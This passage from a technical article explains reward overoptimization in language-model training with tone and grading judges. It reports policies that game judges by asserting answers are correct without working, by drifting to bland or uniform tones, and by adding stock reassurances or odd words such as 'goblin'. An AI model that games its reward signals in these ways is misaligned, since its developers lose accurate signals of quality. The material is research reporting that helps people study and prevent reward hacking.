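|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 62% | 13% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 63% | 31% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | under 1% | 31% | 69% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.68 |

At first the tone reward improves quality, because it mostly replaces rude answers with clear ones. But an answer becomes more likely only while its tone score is above the policy's mean. When $\lambda$ has fallen to about 0.28, the mean reaches 0.7, which is the clear answer's score. After that, only the bland answer scores above the mean, and it replaces the clear one. Mean quality peaks even earlier, near $\lambda = 0.4$. The mean tone score keeps rising all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline in quality.

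Making the bland answer rarer at the start helps less than one might expect, because the formula multiplies the odds of bland against clear by $e^{0.3/\lambda}$, which is 1.8 at $\lambda = 0.5$ but 20 at $\lambda = 0.1$. In the example, the bland answer overtakes the clear one at about $\lambda = 0.14$. If it had started out ten times rarer, it would still have done so at about $\lambda = 0.07$. A fault that is very rare in samples from the original model can therefore dominate samples from the trained one.

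Real training runs don't reach the optimum immediately. Ziegler and colleagues calculated the best achievable reward for their sentiment classifier, and after two million sampled continuations their policies still fell well short of it. More training closed most of the gap. The formula is therefore more accurate for long runs than for short ones.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train and check smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

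They optimized with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This selection also moves the output away from the policy's usual answers, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimization went on. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting score to 0, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

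$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly further optimization erodes it. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Taken literally, the second formula means that a run which goes $e$ times as far as the best stopping point, or about 2.7 times, has lost everything it gained.

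The formulas are empirical fits, but the one for best-of-n, which Gao and colleagues chose using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

In these experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance from the original model. It only made the policy settle closer to the original model, much as stopping the run early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

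The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4's comparisons as the gold standard. With all three, quality rose and then fell as the penalty loosened, and the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Under loose penalties, most runs performed best after training on the first quarter of the data.

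One cause is that the preference data leave most answers unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two labels, which rank the first two answers in opposite orders. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two answers minimizes DPO's loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated. A developer who trains with DPO on a tone judge's rankings of answer pairs therefore runs much the same risk as one who trains directly on the judge's scores.

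Model size matters too. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a policy with 1 billion parameters deteriorated almost at once, while one with 6.9 billion held up better. In DPO the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, which may explain the apparent disagreement. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that with reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size of proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so policies trained against larger proxies peaked higher and later.

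### Random error and systematic error

Random errors waste optimization but don't make quality fall. Suppose that the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is then the gain in proxy score multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

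If the two variances are equal, answers that score 2 points above average are on average 1 point better. The policy therefore improves half as much as its score does, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Random disagreement among labellers about tone does this milder kind of harm.

Training lowers quality only if the judge gives higher scores to worse answers. Gao and colleagues suspect that this happens mainly when the policy moves beyond the kind of text the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately. The meal-box example shows that quality can also fall without unfamiliar text. The policy could write the bland answer from the start, and the judge scored it exactly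 as a rubric for supportiveness requires.

More preference data would reduce errors in what the reward model has learned, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one in a September 2026 revision of the theory. They prove, for normally distributed rewards, that the gain $\Delta$ in true reward obeys

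$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The data term comes from a simple limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and carry no information about the rest, and the best of $N$ normally distributed draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average.

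Gao and colleagues' curves let a developer predict the peak from the size of the reward model. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the data, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

To test the law, they had a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. The best achievable gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by only 40 percent over that range. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern persisted when noise changed about a third of the labels. The proxies in these tests only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy, so the law still needs to be tested with policy training.

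A larger judge or more data would not necessarily fix a tone reward. In both studies the labels came from the gold model, so better learning brought the proxy closer to the gold score. Tone labels measure tone, which can differ from what people actually want. In the meal-box example, the judge already measures tone without error, so another 300,000 comparisons of supportiveness would not change any number in the table. A prompted judge has no $M$ of its own to put in the formula. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the general problem of a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

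A larger judge helps when a smaller one misapplies its instructions, as the small graders in OpenAI's work on refusals did. But if the rubric asks only for a respectful and supportive answer, a larger judge will apply it more faithfully and still score the bland answer highest.

### Why accuracy tests can mislead

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answer pairs before they train with it. The meal-box judge would do well on such a test. Given two different answers from the untrained policy, it scores the better one higher in 83 percent of cases, because most pairs contain the harsh answer and the clear one. With answers from the policy trained at $\lambda = 0.1$, that figure falls below 1 percent. The judge hasn't changed, but almost every pair now contains the clear answer and the bland one, which it ranks in the wrong order.

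*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) found a similar gap between test results and training results in creative writing, where quality is also a matter of taste. The researchers trained a gold judge on Reddit votes for stories, then used it to label pairs of stories for training smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others gave the verdict directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with a direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge than the one trained with a reasoning judge.

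Even a single judge could become more accurate and less useful. After 250 steps of its own training, one reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels 79.2 percent of the time, and after 300 steps 82.3 percent, but the earlier version trained the better policy. In another run, a policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained by the same model without any judge training stood at 542 at that point. (These are Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a scale, as in chess.)

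The advantage of the direct judges is uncertain, because the gold judge also gives direct verdicts and belongs to the same model family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the resulting stories, those from policies trained with direct judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Work by Rafailov and colleagues supports the broader finding. For DPO and a related method, they found little or no relation between how accurately a policy's implied reward ranked preference pairs and how good its summaries were.

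Raychev and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, and the weakest one they tried gave the highest gold rating. So loosening the penalty doesn't always lower quality within the range an experiment covers. The gold rating may peak at an even weaker penalty, and nobody can locate that peak from the proxy score alone.

### The missing curve for tone

No published experiment appears to have plotted an overoptimization curve for a tone reward, which would show how the judge's score and an independent measure of quality change as the model moves further from the original. The closest substitutes are each missing part of this.

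Ziegler and colleagues tracked their sentiment classifier's score at increasing KL divergence, but their hired readers compared only finished policies, so the readers' judgments don't show where quality peaked. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), allowing the policy to move further raised its sentiment score but made its text less fluent. Fluency is only part of quality, though, and the bland answer about the meal boxes is perfectly fluent. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) plots reward against KL divergence for several training methods, but a sentiment classifier serves as both the proxy and the ground truth, so the plots can't show the two diverging.

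The formula for the optimum holds whatever the score measures, so it applies to tone judges too. The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't carry over, because they describe reward models of general quality. Quality may not even rise at first. It did in the meal-box example because the untrained policy was rude half the time, but few current chatbots are that rude. If the policy starts with 90 percent clear answers and 10 percent bland ones, mean quality falls from 0.83 to 0.78 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and to 0.42 at $\lambda = 0.1$, without rising first. A tone reward may therefore help least when developers have already made the chatbot polite.

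An experiment would also have to separate the judge's influence from the penalty's. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), a stronger KL penalty made the sentiment of summaries less varied, while their overlap with reference summaries improved slightly. If that holds more widely, a developer who strengthens the penalty to limit a tone judge's influence may still make the tone less varied. An experiment could distinguish the two effects by training one set of policies with the tone reward and another without it, at the same range of penalties, provided that people rated at every stage whether the answers had helped.

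## Which of a judge's flaws gets exploited first

A judge can have a dozen flaws, but a single training run usually exploits only one or two of them. Whichever trick the policy learns first soon fills its answers and crowds out the rest. In the most direct experiment on the question, the trick that fooled the judge most often came first in only half of the runs where exploitation occurred. How often the policy already used a trick before training also affected which one came first.

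### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that mark mathematics by comparing the policy's answer with a reference answer and accepting or rejecting it. These judges rarely make mistakes on ordinary answers, but some also accept responses without any mathematics, such as a bare assertion that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 families of these empty responses from earlier work.

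A policy can learn a trick only if it happens to produce it and the judge happens to reward it. The number of undeserved rewards that a pattern collects per training step, at the start of training, is its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers sampled per step, $\hat{p}$ (the propensity) is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as correct. In one run with 256 answers per step, a claim of authority appeared in 2.1 percent of the starting policy's answers and the judge accepted it on 61 percent of problems, so its exposure was 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern on 90 percent of problems, but that pattern appeared in only 0.6 percent of answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the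 claim of authority first.

Without intervention, the policy, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such responses. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 families. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They made three starting policies, and in each one a given pattern replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the fine-tuning examples. They rotated these percentages so that every pattern received each one once. A judge's false-positive rates stayed the same, so the design separates the effect of the policy's habits from that of the judge's weaknesses.

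They then ran GRPO 36 times against seven judges, for 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it ranked highest on neither factor.

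Those 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are less independent than they look. Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, make the result more convincing. In each, Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns, chosen so that exposure favoured one and a single factor favoured the other, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in four of them, and propensity alone in the other two.

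Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, a pattern took over after 234 to 804 undeserved rewards, so doubling the exposure about halved the number of steps before takeover. The researchers' fitted line gives 138 steps for an exposure of 2 and 67 for an exposure of 4. For the original policy, whose exposure was below 0.03 even against a judge that accepted everything, the line gives more than 10,000 steps, though this is far outside the range of the data.

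Choosing between two of the seven judges by accuracy would have selected the worse reward. One was a version of the other with extra training in checking answers. This specialist was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9 percent against its parent's 93.3, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the parent in only one. The specialist accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60 percent of problems, while the parent accepted them on 13 and 37 percent.

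Blocking a known trick did little to delay exploitation. In four runs, an added rule rejected one pattern outright. When the rule blocked the pattern that fooled the judge most often, the policy exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited before. When the rule blocked the pattern that had come first, the policy exploited another, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

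### Why difficulty matters

Lyu and colleagues used a pool of hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a pool of easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited planted patterns in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones, although some patterns in the easy runs had exposures as high as 9.4.

Part of the reason lies in how GRPO rescales rewards. It divides each answer's distance from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation, and the result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces the answer. If the judge gives 1 or 0 and accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, the mean is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted answer therefore has the advantage

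$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer in the group, 0.9 when it accepts four and 0.35 when it accepts seven. On a hard problem, an empty response may be the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, and training reinforces it nearly three times as strongly as it would in a group with four accepted answers. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation, apart from the factor of 7/8, and points out that a lucky guess gets the same weight as a reasoned answer.

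Rejections matter as well. A pattern gains from training only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the pattern's advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Suppose a pattern fools the judge half the time. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 20 percent of answers, the expression equals +0.75. On easy problems, with about 65 percent accepted, it equals −0.31, so training makes the pattern rarer. This explains the easy runs better than the size of a single reward does. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied the expression by propensity, the resulting score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did. (The two pools also differed in where the problems came from, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.)

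The same condition explains why the policy sometimes moves on to a second exploit. Once most outputs in each group use one trick, the group's mean reward approaches that trick's acceptance rate, and only a trick that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In six runs the policy later exploited a second pattern, and every time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

A reward for tone is usually only one part of the total reward, and in that case easy prompts may not protect against exploitation of the judge's flaws. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes writing tasks with a visible score for following instructions and a secret bonus for using the word "silver". Half of the answers contained the word after 38 training steps when the task was so hard that the visible score stayed near zero, after 47 or 51 steps when the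 model could already do the task perfectly, and after 58 or 77 steps when the model could still improve at it. These were short runs of a model with a billion parameters, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

GRPO's arithmetic gives a reason to expect this pattern. Suppose all eight answers to an easy question are correct and earn 1 point each, and one earns an extra 0.1 for its pleasant tone. Subtracting the mean removes the points for correctness, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining difference, so the pleasant answer has an advantage of 2.5. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantage. On questions that a chatbot already answers well, tone can determine the whole update, however small its weight in the total reward. Developers who skip the division avoid this particular enlargement.

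### A known bias added to a clean judge

Mathematics has the advantage that a program can check the true answer. For open-ended questions nobody knows an answer's true quality exactly, and a real judge's biases are hard to tell apart. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by adding a bias of their own. Their environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), trains the policy on

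$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\mathrm{unbiased}}$ is a language model's score for the answer under a rubric. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise, and the bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. Because the environment records the two parts separately, researchers can see when the total rises without the clean score. The clean judge is free only of the planted bias, but its scores differed from those of two researchers by an average of just 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

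The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each run planted one of four biases: a preference for certain words, for a fixed layout, for self-praise, or for blessing phrases, which Wang and colleagues class as a bias of tone. The onset of exploitation is the first step at which two things are true together: the biased score has pulled clearly ahead of the clean one, and the planted feature is common among the highest-scoring answers. (The researchers tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result.)

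The table shows the results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics. The untrained model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench test.

| Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Tone: blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Words: a stock friendly closing | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

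The researchers classify the second bias as one of vocabulary, but it also concerns manner, since the favoured words form a friendly sign-off. So the policy learned both ways of sounding nice within 100 steps and took several times as long to learn to praise itself.

Training with the clean judge raised the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, by 4.6 points. Training with the tone-biased judge raised it by only 0.4, because the model mostly learned to be gracious instead. The two models scored almost the same on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares chatbots' answers (10.7 with the tone bias and 10.6 without). Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's own judge has some of the same biases that the model learned to exploit.

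They explain the order of the onsets by how strongly each feature is associated with good answers early in training. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds that a successful answer has the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does, over the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means no association. Self-praise has a ratio of 0.57, so if 10 percent of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, about 6 percent of successful ones would. Training for quality also reinforces features that often accompany good answers, and it works against those that mostly accompany bad ones.

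Within each of the two datasets, the onsets follow the odds ratios perfectly, but each dataset has only three biases. The rule fails across the datasets. When the researchers doubled the bonus, the layout bias on their other dataset had an odds ratio of 0.95 and an onset at step 262, while the friendly closing on HealthBench had a lower ratio, 0.87, but an earlier onset, at step 70. The size of the bonus also mattered, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for the friendly closing from step 133 to step 70.

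The odds ratio also leaves out how common a feature is. The clearest evidence that this matters is a run on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks, where the policy never exploited the tone bias even though the bonus was the same. Qwen3-4B produced the required tone in 99 percent of trials when asked to, so inability doesn't explain the result. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite closings are rare in such tasks, so the policy seldom earned the bonus by chance. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the propensity was too low.

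A habit that is rare before training may just take longer to spread. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, a small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. A word that appeared in 7.8 percent of stories before training reached half of them in 11 steps, while one that started at 0.3 percent took 45 steps. "Tuesday", which doesn't fit the setting, started at 0.16 percent and reached 48 percent by step 100. The tone bias on VerInstruct might also have taken hold in a longer run.

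### Which exploits of tone should come early

No published study appears to have measured exposure for a real judge of tone, so what follows is an inference from mathematics judges with planted patterns and from deliberately biased rubric judges.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns because an ordinary model almost never produces them. Patterns that exploit a judge of tone don't have to be planted, because developers have already trained chatbots to be polite and cautious. Mild phrasing, caveats and courteous closings are therefore common before training on a tone reward begins. Fine-tuning data can also bring back rare habits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a tiny share of cheating examples in that data was enough to make otherwise robust models cheat once reinforcement learning began.

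Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) provide a starting rate for hedging in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, in complete and incomplete versions, and marked which answers expressed doubt unprompted. The models hedged in 11.1 percent of their correct answers and 24.7 percent of their wrong ones. Suppose that 15 percent of a policy's answers are hedged and that the judge gives undeserved credit to 30 percent of those. With 256 answers per step, the exposure is about 11.5. In the main runs with mathematics judges, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 1.92. Hedging should therefore become common quickly if the judge credits hedged answers more often than the rest.

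The odds-ratio account suggests the opposite. Models hedge more when they are wrong, and hedging has an odds ratio of about 0.38 in Sadi and colleagues' figures, lower than that of self-praise in CHERRL. If the reward also measures correctness well, it will discourage hedging at first and may delay the exploit for a long time. A reward that measures only tone would not have this effect. The order of the exploits may therefore depend on what else the developer rewards, as well as on the judge's flaws.

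Uniform neutrality has the highest starting rate, but a habit that common leaves little to reinforce. If 95 percent of a policy's answers already have the same flat tone, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers contain no other tone, and the judge's bias toward flatness has no effect within them. The remaining groups still favor flatness, so the policy will probably lose its last lively answers slowly. Stylistic laundering should come later, because a well-behaved chatbot rarely produces the objectionable content that polite wording would disguise.

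These forecasts compare exploits within one run and are less informative about how soon exploitation starts in different runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) analysed 325 runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. A policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach cheating in half of its answers. The order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per prompt all changed the timing. Putting easy prompts first, a common practice, led to cheating sooner than many other orders did.

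A developer could still estimate exposure before training with a tone judge. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled answers for each starting policy and pool of problems, about 5 percent of what one training run generates. They also had a program that recognized wrong answers, so they knew which of the judge's acceptances were mistakes. For tone, people would have to read a sample of the answers the judge scored highly and decide which deserved their scores.

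## Uniform tone and stock phrases

People write differently to a grieving friend, a newly promoted colleague and a tax office, and a chatbot that has learned from their writing can do the same. A reward for tone tends to reduce this variety. The policy moves towards whichever tone loses the fewest points across prompts, and then towards the few words that most easily signal that tone.

### Why one tone wins on every prompt

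Suppose a rubric gives a reply 1 point unless it contains inappropriate emotion, and a user writes that their father has died. Warm replies are appropriate here, but the judge wrongly rejects one in ten, and the policy can't predict which. The judge never rejects a flat reply, so warm replies average 0.9 points and flat ones 1.0.

Let $\lambda$ again be the weight of the KL penalty. The best policy multiplies the odds of a flat reply against a warm one by $e^{0.1/\lambda}$. If the original model answered such messages warmly nine times in ten, the share of flat replies rises from 10 percent to 45 percent at $\lambda = 0.05$, and to 94 percent at $\lambda = 0.02$. This judge makes few mistakes, but they all count against warm replies, because a flat reply contains no emotion to misjudge. A penalty on emotion therefore favours flat replies even where the rubric allows warmth.

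If the rubric rewards a positive tone instead, cheerful replies score higher and the policy drifts towards constant cheer. A developer can ask for cheer only where it fits, but the result then depends on how well the judge recognizes where it doesn't. Even a rubric that never mentions tone can push the policy towards a particular tone, because many judges react to emotional wording.

Sameness across answers has no effect on the reward at all. The average reward on a prompt $x$ is

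$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

and each answer's score $r(x,y)$ stays the same however often the policy gives that answer. If one opening scores 0.80 and another 0.81, a policy that always uses the second averages 0.81, which is more than any mixture of the two can reach. Only the KL penalty favours keeping both, and it does so by holding the policy near the original proportions, whether or not those were any good.

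*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) shows that, with typical settings, the optimal policy often has a single peak. A policy can therefore lose variety simply because training has found that optimum.

GRPO doesn't correct stock phrases that recur across prompts, because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy tells every user who describes a problem, "That took real courage to share." The judge scores one conversation at a time, and in any single conversation the sentence may be kind and apt. It becomes empty only because so many other users receive it too, and the training data for one prompt doesn't show that. If every answer in a group contains the sentence, it also doesn't affect their relative scores, so training doesn't discourage it.

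### Weddings and reassurance

A stock phrase can raise a judge's score with a smaller KL penalty than a real change of tone. Suppose the policy used a reassuring sentence in one answer out of a thousand and now uses it in all of them. The KL divergence is then about $\log 1000$, or 6.9. If the policy instead adjusts its wording throughout an answer of 300 tokens, so that each token is on average 10 percent more likely under the new policy than under the old one, the divergence is $300 \times \log 1.1$, or about 29. If the judge gives both answers the same score, the KL penalty favours the stock sentence. The policy can also reuse that sentence for any subject, whereas it has to work out a suitable tone for each user.

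In an extreme early case, a model's output converged on a single subject. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post from the AI company Conjecture, relates an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its continuations ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The story usually got there by plausible steps, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

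The account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the researchers tried only openings from a collection of fiction. Still, the outcome makes sense for a crude judge of sentiment. Such a judge may give more confident positive ratings to weddings than to reconciliations or good harvests, so that a wedding scores best however the story began. The text also stayed fluent, unlike the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a KL penalty, so someone who read only one story might have noticed nothing wrong.

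The other early case is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which trained a chatbot to be harmless without human labels of harm. Instead, a language model compared pairs of answers under a short list of written principles, and its choices trained the reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model. When reinforcement learning against the preference model went on too long, the chatbot became too harsh with people who made harmful requests, or it added the same comforting phrase, "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

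In one printed example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The reply firmly rejects the idea, then assures the user that they are worthy exactly as they are. A person in distress might welcome that assurance, but here it is unrelated to the question and seems to serve only to make the reply sound caring.

Bai and colleagues tried several repairs and judged the results by reading samples. They rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, and used 16 principles instead of one, which made the preference model's scores more robust. They also softened the labels, because a labelling model that reasoned before choosing was nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent certain, and the chatbot trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the certainty in the labels to between 40 and 60 percent worked best.

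The usual formula for preference models shows how strong that limit is. If the label says that one answer is better with probability $p$, the model learns a gap between the two scores of

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A certainty of 99 percent gives a gap of 4.6, and a certainty of 60 percent gives a gap of 0.41. The limit therefore shrinks the largest gaps more than tenfold, which reduces the pressure to write whatever the labelling model prefers. Responses with reassurance would still score slightly higher than those without it, so the limit slows the drift towards boilerplate but doesn't reverse it.

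### Emotion words without end

Some rewards give credit for the right words but don't penalize extra ones. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a video clip. The reward was a formula that compared the list with labels people had chosen, using emotion wheels (diagrams that group related feelings) to count synonyms as one emotion. It measured how well the model recognized emotions in others, not the tone of the model's own answers, and no language model acted as the judge.

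The policy learned to write long lists of emotion words. Because the formula ignored synonyms, repeating an emotion in other words was not penalized, and each added word was another chance to match a human label. The lists became slow to produce and tiresome to read. The researchers had also dropped the KL penalty because it held back performance, so nothing else in the reward discouraged long lists.

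They then multiplied the reward by a penalty for using more words than the human labellers had. With $m$ words from the labellers and a larger number $n$ from the policy, they tried three versions:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n-m+1} \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n} \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

If the labellers chose three words and the policy lists six, the reward falls to 25, 50 or 61 percent of its former value. All three penalties ended the overlong lists. The accuracy score, which was 68.39 without a penalty, became 67.44, 67.79 and 68.05, so conciseness cost at most one point. The strictest version, $P_1$, also led to what Lian and colleagues call reward degradation, and they recommend the other two. (The mildest has an oddity of its own. When the labellers chose only one word, $\log m$ is zero, and a single extra word removes the whole reward.)

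This repair was easy because people had supplied a correct number of words. A chatbot's developer has no correct number of sympathetic phrases to use. One "I'm sorry" may be enough for a user whose suitcase is missing but too little for one whose parent has died, and a fixed limit would only lead the policy to express a new standard amount of sympathy in every case.

### The goblins

OpenAI has published the fullest account of how a reward for personality produced a verbal habit. In November 2025, after the launch of its GPT-5.1 model, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared in metaphors,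 and nobody found them alarming at that stage.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could then choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy's instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

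The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited.

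The comparison shows that mentions of goblins correlated with high scores, but not that the word itself raised the scores. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "a little goblin in the code" with "a little bug in the code" and rescoring the otherwise unchanged answer would measure the word's own effect, but OpenAI reports no such test. Training makes a word more common in the policy's answers if it reliably appears in high-scoring ones, whether or not it raised their scores.

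OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and other creatures also increased without them. During training, OpenAI measured the rate of creature words with and without the instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. One set of weights produces all of ChatGPT's personalities, so a change made for one can alter the others.

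OpenAI describes a loop in which fine-tuning data then carried the habit into later models. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful answers mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often during reinforcement learning. Developers reuse some of those answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, and the resulting model mentions creatures even more readily. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

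OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy personality, even though GPT-5.5 never offered that personality. Employees noticed the habit immediately in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it.

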